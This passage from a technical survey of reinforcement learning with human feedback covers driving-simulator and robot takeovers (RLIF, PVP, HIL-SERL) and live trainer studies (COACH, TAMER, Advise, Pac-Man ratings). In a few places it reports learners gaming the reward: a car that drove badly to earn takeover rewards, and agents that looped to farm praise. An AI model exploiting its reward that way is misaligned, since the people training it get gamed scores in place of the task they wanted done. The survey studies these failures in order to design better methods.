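Delivering feedback through the reward shows no comparable disadvantage in final performance. In Skiing, FRESH matched the human expert and beat an agent that simply followed the feedback networks, even though its bonuses never faded. The GUIDE experiments lasted only 20 minutes, and Ji and Chen's at most an hour, which is too short to show where the agents' performance would have leveled off.

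In CybORG, the agent guided by a language model performed about as well as the unaided learner after 10,000 episodes. The version that followed single recommendations became unstable between about episodes 5,200 and 6,600, thousands of episodes after its guidance had ended. Tholl and colleagues suspect that the overconfident policy from the guided phase caused this instability. Writing advice directly into a policy can therefore also have lasting drawbacks.

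## Human takeovers in driving simulators and on robots

A person supervising a real car or robot arm often can't wait for the learner to respond to a rating, so they take the wheel, or move the arm with a hand controller, and give control back once the trouble is over. Takeovers are the practical form of control sharing, which Knox and Stone tested in small tasks by letting a human-reward model act at random moments. When a person chooses the moment, the timing is also informative, because people usually take over when the learner is doing badly.

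Suppose a simulated car is heading for a parked van. The policy outputs a command to drive straight on, but the person takes over and steers left. The learner can use this event in several ways.

| Use of the takeover | What happens in the example | Access to the learner | Needs another reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | The step just before the takeover earns −1 | The reward channel and a record of executed actions | No |
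| Labels on action values | The value of "left" moves toward +1 and the value of "straight" toward −1 | The training objective of the value network | No |
| Demonstration to imitate | The policy learns to steer left in that state | The training objective of the policy | No |
| Ordinary experience | The learner stores "left", its reward and the next state like any other step | A record of executed actions | Yes |

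Takeovers stored as ordinary experience need a separate reward, because a stored step doesn't show whether the action was good unless a reward follows. Penalties and ordinary experience require the least access to the learner but, like control sharing, work best with off-policy learners.

### A penalty for needing help

A safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a collision. A learner that imitates the driver learns to brake late instead of avoiding the situation. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore ignores how good the correction was and uses only the fact that it was needed. The last step before a takeover gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, an action five steps earlier that led to the same takeover has a value of about −0.59, so the penalty also discourages the actions that led to the danger.

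These rewards replace the environment reward, so the person's interventions define the task. A robot that stands still gets the highest possible return unless the person also takes over when it does nothing.

Luo and colleagues used RLPD as the learner, an off-policy actor-critic algorithm that trains on a mixture of earlier data and new experience, and changed only the data it received. Of the ways to use a takeover that researchers have tested on robots, this comes closest to being agent-agnostic.

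In simulation, a trained policy played the expert. If a separate value function gave the expert's action a higher value than the learner's by more than a margin δ, the expert took over with a probability of about 0.95, and otherwise with a probability of about 0.05. The comparison was with HG-DAgger, which trains the policy to imitate the expert's actions during takeovers. The table shows the results with the weakest expert in each task, on a scale where 100 is the score of a reference expert.

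| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF | RLIF with random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen with a robot hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking on two legs | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping on one leg | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

RLIF far outperformed its weak teachers, but HG-DAgger received different takeovers. HG-DAgger's expert intervened when its action differed from the learner's by more than a threshold, without consulting the value function. With randomly timed takeovers, the two methods scored about the same on average across all expert levels in the pen task (35 for RLIF and 38 for HG-DAgger) and in walking (67 each). Most of RLIF's advantage in those tasks depended on an expert who knew when to intervene. In hopping, RLIF still led by 91 to 51 with random timing, so something else must have helped. With a very good walking expert and random takeovers,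 HG-DAgger scored slightly higher than RLIF (113 against 109).

Luo and colleagues also bound how far the learned policy falls short of the optimal one:

loss ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ)

V_exp is the value of the expert's own policy, V_ref is the value of the policy behind the judge's value function, and ε measures how often the learned policy differs from them. For imitation, the first term is just V* − V_exp, so the formula favors RLIF when a person is better at recognizing mistakes than at correcting them.

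However, the takeover rule from the simulations doesn't guarantee this. It compares the learner's action with the expert's, so a learner that copies a poor expert exactly triggers only the takeovers that happen by chance. Suppose a task has one state and two actions, with a reward of 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. The judge's policy always takes the first and the expert always takes the second. A learner that copies the expert gets the best possible takeover score but no environment reward. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, its loss is 10, while the formula allows a loss of 1. A learner can therefore avoid takeovers without beating the expert, although RLIF did beat the expert in every simulation with a weak one.

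A person supplied the takeovers on a real robot arm, which learned from camera images to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimeters. After 20 minutes of training, including pauses and resets, it succeeded in every test. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a 95% success rate. The timing of the person's takeovers was informative enough for the robot to learn both tasks without an environment reward or changes to the learning algorithm.

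### Labels on action values

Proxy value propagation (PVP) also replaces the environment reward, but it requires access to the value network. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, train the network to reduce

[Q(s, a_h) − 1]² + [Q(s, a_n) + 1]²

where a_h is the person's action and a_n is the action the learner had proposed. An ordinary temporal-difference update with a reward of zero then spreads the labels to other states. If an action leads to a state whose best action has a value of 1, its own value moves toward γ. Without this spreading, the success rate in a driving simulator fell from 86% to 22%.

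Peng and colleagues explain why they did not send the labels as rewards. The person's action was executed, so the learner can store it with a reward of +1 and the state that followed. The learner's own proposed action was never executed, so there is no next state from which to compute its value, and only the +1 remains. In a preliminary experiment, the agent learned nothing useful because it could collect this reward by driving badly until the person took over.

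This failure comes from rewarding the wrong step, not from using the reward channel. RLIF penalizes the last action the learner executed before the takeover, so a takeover lowers the learner's reward instead of raising it. Action pruning uses the current state as the missing next state and adds a penalty. Peng and colleagues tested neither method, so their experiment doesn't show that value labels are better than a well-designed reward.

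The main test used MetaDrive, a driving simulator with heavy traffic, where people took over with a keyboard. PVP ran on TD3. The table also includes Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), an imitation method that gives extra weight to takeovers.

| Method | Steps driven by a person | Total steps | Success on new roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 86% |
| PVP with environment reward added | 12,800 | 40,000 | 76% |
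| IWR | 35,800 | 45,000 | 47% |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 5% |
| TD3 with environment reward only | 0 | 1,000,000 | 70% |

The car crashed about 77 times during training with PVP and about 1,740 times during training with TD3 alone. In CARLA, another driving simulator, PVP reached 73%, IWR 60% and HG-DAgger 47%. The imitation methods' results appear to come from single runs, and Peng and colleagues report the best version of the policy from each run, so small differences mean little.

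Adding the environment reward did not help in either simulator, and success in CARLA fell to 47%. Peng and colleagues suspect that the reward doesn't match what people want. The reward may also conflict with the labels, because the labels keep values near 1 or −1, while a good driver's return in MetaDrive is about 350 per episode. The experiment therefore doesn't show that takeovers make an environment reward useless in general.

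Other parts of PVP mattered as much as the labels. Half of every training batch came from steps with a person in control, so that the learner did not forget rare corrections. Without this rule, success in CARLA was 33%, lower than HG-DAgger's. The policy also had to act without random exploration. When Peng and colleagues used a random policy, the car swerved so often that the people supervising it found it hard to respond. Success fell to 20%, although they drove nearly twice as many steps. A program outside the learner can't switch off such exploration, so some black-box learners are much easier for a person to supervise than others.

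### Corrections as ordinary experience

Jianlan Luo and Sergey Levine, who had worked on RLIF, kept the environment reward in a later system, HIL-SERL. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses it to train one or two robot arms to assemble computer parts, furniture and a car dashboard. The robot gets a reward only when a classifier detects from camera images that the task is complete. Training starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and then a person corrects the robot with a 3D mouse whenever it gets stuck.

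The learner is again based on RLPD. It draws half of each training batch from a buffer of demonstrations and half from a buffer of the robot's own experience. HIL-SERL stores every correction in both, so the learner samples a correction more often than a step the robot took alone. This requires access to the learner's buffers but not to its values or policy. An outside program without that access could still deliver each correction once, as an ordinary step.

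HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials on each of 12 tasks and subtasks. Most took between one and two and a half hours of training, and fitting a timing belt took six. HG-DAgger was trained with the same number of episodes and a similar number of corrections. On the ten tasks where people corrected both systems, HG-DAgger's success rate averaged 54%, ranging from 2% on the timing belt to 95% on clipping a cable into place. The published average of 49.7% includes two tasks in which the imitation policy had only demonstrations. Over all tasks with recorded times, HIL-SERL averaged 5.4 seconds per task, compared with 9.6 for the imitation policies.

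The corrections were essential for at least some of these tasks. When trained with 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the robot inserted a memory card in 48% of trials and never assembled the dashboard. Luo and colleagues also advise against repeated long takeovers that end in success, which can make the learner overestimate its values early in training. This probably happens because the value network learns to assign high values to states from which only the person can succeed. The person therefore has to know something about the learner, even though the program needs little access to it.

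Later methods tend to change more of the learning algorithm. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) mentions ConRFT, which combines imitation with Q-learning, and HAPO, which uses interventions to steer a large pretrained robot model away from bad motions. *ReF-HIL* (2026) reshapes the critic around the actions people choose and compares the result with HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger on five tasks with the same robot arm. This compares a method that changes the critic with one that stores corrections as experience. But people correct each method while it learns, and the policies make different mistakes, so the methods can't receive identical corrections. The comparison also uses public versions of the rival methods adapted to a new robot, and their settings may not suit it equally well.

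### Control and feedback at the same time

A person can also guide a robot without overriding it. Mathewson and Pilarski (2017), in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, used a simulated humanoid robot whose right elbow bent and straightened automatically. An actor-critic learner had to make the left elbow copy the right one. The person flexed a wrist in time with the robot's right arm, and an armband turned the muscle activity into a signal that became part of the learner's state. The person could also press keys to add +1 or −0.5 to the environment reward.

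Both signals reached the learner through channels that an outside program can control, so the experiment compares two agent-agnostic channels with each other and with their combination. Thirteen people took part in three conditions in random order: muscle control alone, key presses with a simulated muscle signal, and both together. Each run lasted about five minutes, and the environment reward was present throughout.

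The conditions did not differ significantly in how quickly the robot learned or in its error over the last 5,000 steps. This is only weak evidence that they work equally well, because the task was easy enough for every run to converge. People tended to give less feedback when they also had to control the arm, and some trained a less accurate robot that way.

Timing also put the feedback at a disadvantage. People took about 20 steps to react to a movement, but the program carried only 1% of each key press over to the next step. Much of the feedback therefore probably reached a later action than the one the person was judging. TAMER reduces this problem by spreading feedback over earlier steps.

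In an earlier test with one person, Mathewson and Pilarski (2016) compared sources of reward in *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent*. Human reward alone produced the largest errors. In simulation, adding human reward to a fixed environment reward produced smaller errors than the environment reward alone.

### One method for several kinds of policy

A method can also be general in the kinds of policy it trains. Some robot policies output an action directly. Diffusion policies start from random noise and refine it into an action over many steps, and other policies write an action piece by piece, as a language model writes text. An algorithm designed for one kind often works badly with another. Mark, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Agnostic RL*, use one procedure for all of them:

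1. Sample several actions from the policy.
2. Keep the actions to which the critic gives the highest values.
3. Adjust each of these slightly in the direction that raises its value.
4. Train the policy to imitate the improved actions.

The last step uses whatever supervised training the policy already has, so the algorithm doesn't need to send gradients through the policy's internal steps. The algorithm therefore doesn't depend on the kind of policy, but it isn't agent-agnostic in Abel and colleagues' sense, because it has to train the policy and needs a critic. It learns from environment reward and the robot's own trials, with no takeovers.

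On eight simulated tasks, each scored out of 100, a diffusion policy trained this way scored a total of 711. IDQL, the best of three methods designed for diffusion policies, scored 540, but it learned its critic with a different algorithm. When Mark and colleagues combined their procedure with IDQL's critic algorithm, it scored a total of 236 on three kitchen tasks, compared with IDQL's 232. The general method therefore matched the specialized one, and much of the gap across the eight tasks probably came from the critic.

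On a real arm, the procedure raised the success rate for putting a cup on a rack from 55% to 90%. It also improved OpenVLA, a pretrained robot model with 7 billion parameters, from 40% to 70% after an hour of initial trials and 40 minutes of further training. The main drawback was computation, because the procedure samples several actions for each state. For OpenVLA, Mark and colleagues had to halve the number of samples and store them for reuse.

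### What success rates on robots can show

RLIF's peg insertion shows that a robot can learn a precise task when takeovers are given to an unmodified learner as rewards. It doesn't show whether a method with more access to the learner would have needed ten minutes instead of twenty. HIL-SERL's results are even harder to attribute to one cause because the system also includes a pretrained vision network, a controller that limits contact forces, a success classifier and a separate critic for the gripper. Its lead over HG-DAgger reflects the advantage of learning from a reward over copying a person, even though HG-DAgger has more direct influence on the policy.

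A robot that succeeds in all 100 trials could still have a true failure rate of about 3%, and two methods that both score 100% may have needed very different amounts of help. The trials measure how reliable a trained policy is, but not how much the result would vary if the policy were retrained with another person.

None of these studies gave the same recorded takeovers to one learner in different forms. RLPD would suit such a test because both RLIF and HIL-SERL build on it. A researcher could keep the robot, vision network and recordings fixed, and compare using the takeovers as penalties, value labels or ordinary experience. The recordings would still contain the mistakes of whichever policy was running at the time, so a learner that no longer made those mistakes would need new corrections.

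## Studies with people training the agent live

Recorded praise and corrections go out of date as the learner changes. A correction, for example, no longer applies once the learner stops making the mistake that prompted it. The earlier experiments did not account for this, because their stored models and simulated teachers gave the same kind of answer however much the learner had changed. A live trainer reacts late, gets tired, compares the agent with what it was doing a few minutes ago, and may lose patience when it behaves erratically. Some methods provoke these reactions more than others, so a method can need few environment steps and still demand a lot from the trainer.

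Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had untrained people teach a simulated robot a new task by controlling its reward, to test whether such reward is compatible with what learning algorithms expect. Cederborg and colleagues, summarizing such research, report that people also use the evaluation buttons to encourage the agent or to comment on what they think it will do next. They also report that people give more praise than criticism and stop praising an agent once it seems to have learned its task.

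### Feedback that depends on the agent's recent behavior

Trainers may give less and less feedback because they get bored, or because they judge each action against what the agent usually does, so good behavior stops standing out. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested the second explanation in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, using participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones, and rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50.

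MacGlashan and colleagues programmed the dog's moves in advance. For two episodes, a "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog took a needlessly long way around them, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third episode every dog took the long way around, so all participants rated the same first step. The average rating was 9.8 after bad behavior, −18.3 after alright behavior and −10.8 after good behavior. The rating after bad behavior differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. MacGlashan and colleagues do not report the number of participants.

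They propose that human feedback resembles the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the average of the action values under the agent's current policy. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. While the agent always takes the worst action, the middle action has an advantage of 2 − 1 = 1 and gets praise. Once the agent always takes the best action, the middle action has an advantage of 2 − 3 = −1 and gets criticism, while the best action has an advantage of 0 and gets no feedback. The dog experiment fits this only loosely. A dog that took the long way in all three episodes had an advantage of zero because its behavior had not changed, yet people gave it −18.3.

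An ordinary reward is a fixed function of the state and action, so a learner can add it up to find out which policy earns most. Adding up advantages doesn't work this way, because they measure actions against the policy's own average, and every policy the trainer has got used to therefore earns an average of zero per step, whether it is good or bad. If people also praise more than they criticize, an agent that lapses and recovers may collect more than one that behaves well throughout. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the recognition that human feedback is not an MDP reward as the central theoretical contribution of this research.

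The problem also affects methods that use feedback outside the reward channel. Action biasing and control sharing rely on a human-reward model Ĥ, which is also a fixed function of state and action, so they keep using praise that the trainer gave when the agent was worse. Advise does too, since it never discards a label.

MacGlashan and colleagues' own algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), avoids storing feedback. It changes the policy's parameters w at once:

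w ← w + α f ∇ ln π(a | s)

where f is the trainer's feedback. This looks like a method that needs access to the policy. But a policy-gradient learner that ignored future rewards would make the same update if an outside program sent it f as its reward. The difficulty arises when the agent must also learn from a delayed environment reward, which it does have to add up over time. A single reward channel gives it no way to add up one signal and not the other.

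One of COACH's developers used it to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, to perform five behaviors in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple behaviors but not the two that built on earlier lessons. It also forgot some of its training. In one scenario, the trainer praised the robot many times for staying still near a ball, then later praised it only once. This weaker signal lowered the predicted approval for staying, and the robot drove off. The trainer had to repeat old feedback, and a count of environment steps doesn't isolate that extra effort. The robot had no environment reward, so the test did not measure the effect of combining human feedback with environment reward.

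### Stepping in while the agent learns

A trainer who may arrive at any time can't rely on a weight that shrinks from the first episode. The human signal has to count for more where training was recent and for less elsewhere. Knox and Stone built a module for this in 2012. It divides the state space into overlapping regions and keeps a number eᵢ between 0 and 1 for each region. Each step of training in a region raises its number by up to 0.2, and all the numbers decay while nobody is training. The weight is

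β = c (Σ eᵢfᵢ) / (Σ fᵢ)

where fᵢ measures how strongly the current state belongs to region i, and c is the largest weight allowed. Suppose the car is fully in one region (f = 1) whose number is 0.9, and half in another (f = 0.5) whose number is 0.3. The fraction is (0.9 + 0.15)/1.5 = 0.7, so with c = 100 the weight is 70. The regions need not match the learner's own features, and a program outside the learner could compute all of this.

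In 2011, Knox and colleagues compared reward shaping and action biasing in Mountain Car, using an earlier version of the module. Two trainers each trained the agent for ten episodes of a 500-episode run, starting at the beginning, after 20 episodes or after 60. The study had ten sessions for each combination of trainer, starting time and method, or 120 in total.

Action biasing collected significantly more reward than the unaided learner at all three starting times. After a correction for differences in the car's starting positions, its lead over the optimistic version was less certain for training that began after 60 episodes. Reward shaping helped at first, but its performance collapsed within 50 episodes after the trainer left and took about 100 episodes to recover. Averages over groups of sessions ranged from about 131 to 162 steps per episode with reward shaping, compared with 98 to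 104 with action biasing. Over the whole run, reward shaping did worse than no help, though not always significantly. Knox and colleagues excluded one reward-shaping session in which the car had not reached the goal after 2,500 steps.

Reward shaping had beaten the unaided learner in this task when it used stored models. Knox and colleagues attribute the slump to the updates that pass predicted approval back from one state to the next, which take time to harm performance. The weight, which could be as high as 10, may have contributed. The car could gain by collecting approval in the valley until the weight had fallen below 1, which takes about 100 episodes at the module's rate of decay.

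Neither explanation is complete, because a weight of 10 that faded about as fast had worked with stored models. Poor live models do not explain the slump either. Some of them, used alone, would never have reached the goal from certain starting positions, but sessions with these models did about as well as the rest. The slump did not affect action biasing, which never adds up future praise.

The 2012 experiments left out reward shaping and compared action biasing and control sharing with SARSA(λ) alone. One author trained the agents, starting either at the first episode or after 20 episodes in Mountain Car and 25 in Cart Pole. A stored model can be reused for hundreds of runs, but each live run needed its own session. Sessions took about 8 minutes in Mountain Car and 15 in Cart Pole, so Knox and Stone made only three runs per condition.

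Both methods outperformed the unaided learner in every condition. Even the weakest result, for control sharing in Cart Pole with late training, was almost twice the unaided learner's reward. Three runs are too few for statistical significance, as Knox and Stone acknowledge, and too few to rank the two methods.

Agents trained from the start earned more reward over the whole run. To test whether earlier unaided learning helped the agents trained later, Knox and Stone also counted reward only from the moment training began. By this measure, the late-trained agents did better in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth, despite receiving fewer episodes of training. Knox and Stone call this conclusive, which is too strong a claim for groups of three runs.

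### Why abrupt switches of control confuse a trainer

Under control sharing, the agent can follow the human-reward model on one step and its own policy on the next, so the trainer may see several good and bad actions within a second. MacGlashan and colleagues put a person's reaction time at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. At seven actions per second, the speed of the 2011 experiment, the agent takes between one and six actions in that time. If each source has an even chance of choosing each action, the probability that four actions in a row come from the same source is one in eight. A single key press will therefore often apply to actions from both sources.

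Control sharing changes the agent's behavior less gradually than action biasing, which weighs a model of the trainer's feedback against the learner's own values. Knox and Stone argue that this makes clear feedback harder to give, though they did not measure the difficulty. Control sharing, which doesn't need the learner's values, might therefore perform as well as action biasing with a stored model but still be harder for a live trainer to use.

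The module deals with part of the problem by raising the model's influence gradually, so the learned policy stays visible for a while and the trainer can criticize it. But the agent also needs to respond quickly, because otherwise it seems to ignore the trainer, who then can't learn how to teach it.

### What silence means

People give no feedback on many of an agent's steps, so each method needs a rule for handling those gaps. TAMER ignores them. Cederborg and colleagues examined the alternatives using feedback from 26 volunteers, who judged Pac-Man's moves as correct or bad. The volunteers watched videos instead of training a live agent, so that everyone would rate the same moves. The researchers then used Advise to guide a Q-learner with these ratings, assuming the teacher was 70% accurate.

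All the volunteers first rated the videos without being told what silence meant. They then rated mirrored versions, half after being told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and half after being told that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. The table gives the average score over 1,000 games of learning on two boards.

| Source of the ratings | Board 2 | Board 3 |
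|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means good | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means bad | 459 | 410 |

The human ratings improved the score by 36 points on one board and 59 on the other, compared with 18 on each for the simulated teacher. The reported margins of error are based on counting each person's 30 learning runs as separate samples, so they are too narrow for predicting how another group of volunteers would do.

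Volunteers were silent on about 30% of moves. The agent learned faster when silence was treated as approval than when it was treated as disapproval, even with ratings from people who had been told that silence meant bad. This may have more to do with the videos than with how people use silence, because Pac-Man's moves in them were better than random. When Cederborg and colleagues marked every move in the videos "good", the agent also did better than when they marked every move "bad". If an agent made mostly poor moves, treating silence as disapproval could work better.

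The study did not compare its method with reward shaping. It shows that feedback from ordinary people can work when it influences which action the agent chooses, and that a sentence in the instructions can change the value of that feedback by as much as 42 points.

### Volunteers using all four methods

Yu and colleagues came closer to testing where live feedback should enter the learning algorithm. Ten volunteers guided Q-learners in the small Pac-Man game and in Cart Pole. The study covered action biasing, control sharing, reward shaping, Q augmentation and the algorithm that switches between them. The volunteers gave input on about 1% of steps, mostly early in training. They could slow the game with a key press, and the program repeated their last input until they changed it.

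In Pac-Man, the agent learned faster with action biasing or control sharing than with reward shaping or Q augmentation, and it learned fastest with an algorithm that switched among the four methods. While the agent was improving, this algorithm chose action biasing far more often than the other methods. In Cart Pole, all four methods did only slightly better than Q-learning alone. Yu and colleagues suspect that the continuous movement was too demanding for people and caused them to make mistakes.

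These results match the tests that used stored models in only one of the two games, where action biasing and control sharing again ranked first. Yu and colleagues give learning curves without tables or significance tests. They report 50 runs, five per volunteer, but don't explain how they divided them among the methods. Five runs of an hour or more with each of the five algorithms in both games would have taken each volunteer at least 50 hours, so some of the curves are probably based on fewer runs than the total suggests.

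In Pac-Man, early advice worked much better than advice spread over the whole run or saved for the end. People outperformed the simulated teacher when both advised early, apparently because people approved of several ways to win, as Cederborg and colleagues had found.

### Measuring frustration

Because a simulated teacher can't get annoyed and give up, Krening and Feigh (2018), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, measured people's experience as well as the agent's performance. They recruited 24 people with no expertise in machine learning. Each trained two agents to find an injured person in a game and carry him to the exit while avoiding radiation. Half started with one agent and half with the other, and participants could stop whenever they were satisfied or had had enough.

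One agent used Advise and learned from spoken comments such as "good job" or "you're wasting time". Software for judging the tone of movie reviews sorted these comments into praise and criticism. The other agent followed spoken directions. When a person said "right", it immediately moved right and kept going for several steps, like a pushed object slowed by friction. It remembered the latest direction for each state and followed it whenever it returned there. Both agents otherwise used Bayesian Q-learning.

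Participants rated the second agent as less frustrating, quicker to respond, clearer in how it used their input, better at the task and more intelligent. All five differences were significant. The agent also earned more reward and needed less training time, with about the same amount of human input.

Advise and Newtonian Action Advice both use human input to influence the choice of action, so the experiment compares different degrees of access to the learner, not action selection with reward. Advise reads the learner's action probabilities, while Newtonian Action Advice only replaces the chosen action and gives the learner a record of it. Newtonian Action Advice did better with real people, but the kind of input also differed, so the result can't be attributed to its lower access alone. "Right" identifies one of four actions, whereas "bad" leaves three possible, and a person's tone can be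 misread.

Krening and Feigh also tried having the agent follow advice only some of the time. People found this more frustrating because the agent seemed to disregard them, which supports Knox and Stone's worry about control sharing. Krening and Feigh therefore had the agent obey the advice every time, which can limit its final performance. In a simulation, an agent directed along the shortest path earned a reward of 102, and one directed farther from the radiation earned 100. The second agent would never discover the shorter path on its own in states covered by the advice. Krening and Feigh accept this because the person wanted the safer route, but it still lowers the environment reward.

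A method that fails with a simulated trainer can also work with a live one. When the simulated adviser gave advice on 20% of steps, the agent that followed each direction for five steps ended up with a worse policy than one that followed it for a single step. The five-step agent had learned to walk into walls, and the adviser didn't correct it for many episodes, whereas a person watching would have told it to turn.

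### Trainer time and environment steps

The 2011 Mountain Car study gives the cleanest comparison in environment steps, because both methods received ten episodes of training. At seven steps a second and 150 steps per episode, this took trainers only about three and a half minutes. Action biasing produced a lasting gain, while reward shaping produced a temporary gain followed by a loss.

In a simulator, even a large saving in steps may not justify a person's time, because a Q-learner can complete Yu and colleagues' Pac-Man runs unattended. The time may be easier to justify on a physical robot, where each saved step also reduces wear and supervision. Krening and Feigh let people stop training when they were satisfied, so the trainer's time was a result of the study instead of being fixed in advance. None of these studies compared reward shaping and action biasing in this way.

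Writing down knowledge before training takes effort too. In *Leveraging Human Knowledge in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, Rosenfeld, Taylor and Kraus say that researchers rarely consider human factors when they develop and evaluate methods that use such knowledge. In a larger study, Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues (2018) asked 51 programmers (48 students and three reinforcement learning experts) to speed up learners that store their values in a table. The researchers compared reward shaping, function approximation (computing values from features of the state) and a new method, SASS, on three tasks. In SASS, the designer specifies which state-action pairs are similar, so that one experience can update several table entries.

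Most of the programmers, both experts and students, seemed to find reward shaping the most natural method. Combining it with SASS worked well and took little additional effort. The programmers wrote code in advance and gave no live feedback, so these findings don't contradict the Mountain Car results. They suggest that reward shaping can be easy for the designer even where it hurts the agent's learning.

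Newer work tends to reduce trainers' effort by changing the kind of feedback they give. *CueLearner* (2025) uses relative feedback, which indicates how to improve an action, and trains a separate policy to generalize from it. Unlike someone giving demonstrations or action advice, the trainer doesn't have to know the best action. Live comparisons of where feedback enters the learning process, with the form of feedback held constant, appear to have remained rare since Yu and colleagues' study.

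## What surveys conclude and whether the studies can be pooled

In their survey, Najar and Chetouani give the clearest conclusion, which is that policy shaping performs better overall than shaping the reward or the action values. They cite three studies. Knox and Stone's 2012 comparison does favor the two methods that act only on the choice of action. Griffith and colleagues' experiments favor Advise and action biasing, but control sharing, which is also a form of policy shaping, came last. The third study, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), did not compare shaping methods.

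### What people expect a learner to do with praise

Ho and colleagues asked how people expect a learner to interpret their feedback. A reward-maximizing learner takes the action that it expects to lead to the most total reward from feedback over all future steps. An action-feedback learner treats praise as a comment on the action it just took, and in each state it does whatever earned approval there. The two behave differently if the feedback contains a positive cycle, as the simulated bicycle's did. A positive cycle is a loop on which praise outweighs criticism, so a learner gains reward each time it goes around.

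The task was to teach a virtual dog to reach a house by a path without stepping into the garden. In the first experiment, 39 people rated 24 single moves, each by a different dog, on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). Ho and colleagues added up the ratings along a six-step loop, up the path and back through the garden. The total averaged 1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people. Participants also didn't assume that dogs ignore future rewards, since 92% thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all.

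Seventeen participants praised correct moves and criticized wrong ones, as the action-feedback model predicts. Another 17 praised the dog for staying on the path even when it walked away from the house. Only one gave feedback that would suit a reward-maximizing learner.

In the second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight game days. The dog was scripted to improve until it behaved perfectly on days six and seven, then to walk the loop on day eight. The loop still received 0.67 on average, and 24 people gave it a positive total. Praise for correct moves shrank as the dog improved but did not disappear. This fits only partly with MacGlashan and colleagues' advantage model, which predicts no praise for a fully trained agent. Ho, Cushman and colleagues later examined the same two hypotheses in the journal article *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not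 reinforcements*.

These results are a good reason to be wary of adding praise to the reward, but they can't show that policy shaping performs better, because none of the dogs learned anything. Ho and colleagues left the comparison of learning algorithms for later work. The task also had no environment reward, which can make the loop a net loss. If every step carried a 1-point penalty, the loop would lose 6 points, and its 1.20 of praise would outweigh that only with a combination weight β above 5. Policy shaping would also have trouble with the 17 people who praised any move along the path, because an agent that followed their approval would have little reason to prefer walking towards the house to walking away from it.

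Whether loops cause trouble also depends on whether the task ends at the goal. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* describes later experiments by Knox and Stone in which human reward replaced the environment reward. When reaching the goal ended the episode, agents that added up future praise learned to exploit it, because finishing meant no more praise. The problem went away when the task continued after the goal.

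Najar and Chetouani's second argument for policy shaping is that it works with learners that have no value function. But reward shaping also works with such learners, and action biasing, a form of policy shaping, does not, so this is no reason to prefer policy shaping.

### How surveys classify the methods

Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, are more cautious. They write that effective ways of combining human and environment reward are "yet to be explored", although Knox and Stone had proposed several. Zhang and colleagues group methods by whether they assume feedback is a label for the right action, a reward, an advantage, or a veto on a dangerous action. How well a method works then depends on whether trainers actually give that kind of feedback, which can vary with the task, the trainer and the instructions.

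The survey on intrinsic feedback, which is feedback read from brain signals and similar sources, classifies methods by five design choices, including whether feedback enters through the reward, the values or the policy. It reports that all four of Knox and Stone's methods improved on SARSA(λ) in Mountain Car and Cart Pole. This overstates the results, because reward shaping had no significant effect in Cart Pole. The survey warns that results from such simple tasks may not carry over to harder ones.

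None of these three classifications records how much access to the learner a method needs. Najar and Chetouani come closest with their category of decision biasing, in which advice changes the executed action but none of the agent's internal variables. However, they don't rank decision biasing in their conclusion about performance. Their policy-shaping category also mixes methods that need very different amounts of access.

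The surveys also categorize methods differently. Zhang and colleagues discuss DQN-TAMER under reward shaping, while the intrinsic-feedback survey lists it as policy shaping because DQN-TAMER uses action biasing. Combining the surveys' conclusions about "reward shaping" would therefore mix different methods.

### The direct comparisons

The table lists the experiments in which the same kind of learner received advice from the same source in at least two ways. The last column shows the lead of the best algorithm-specific method over the best agent-agnostic one, with a minus sign where the agent-agnostic method won. A dash means there is a ranking but no figure for the lead. The rankings include control sharing and naive masking, but the lead doesn't, because both need a small extension of the black-box interface.

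| Study | Task | Learner | Teacher | Ranking, best first | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knox and Stone, 2010 | Mountain Car | SARSA(λ) | Stored models of two people | Action biasing; control sharing; reward shaping and Q augmentation | — |
| Knox and Stone, 2012 | Mountain Car, Cart Pole | SARSA(λ) | Stored models | Action biasing and control sharing; Q augmentation; reward shaping | — |
| Knox and colleagues | Mountain Car | SARSA(λ) | Two live trainers | Action biasing; reward shaping | 27 to 64 steps per episode |
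| Griffith and colleagues | Pac-Man | Bayesian Q-learning | Simulated | Advise first in three of four conditions | 0.07 to 0.46 of the possible gain |
| Griffith and colleagues | Frogger | Bayesian Q-learning | Simulated | Advise first in three of four conditions | 0.05 to 0.34 of the possible gain |
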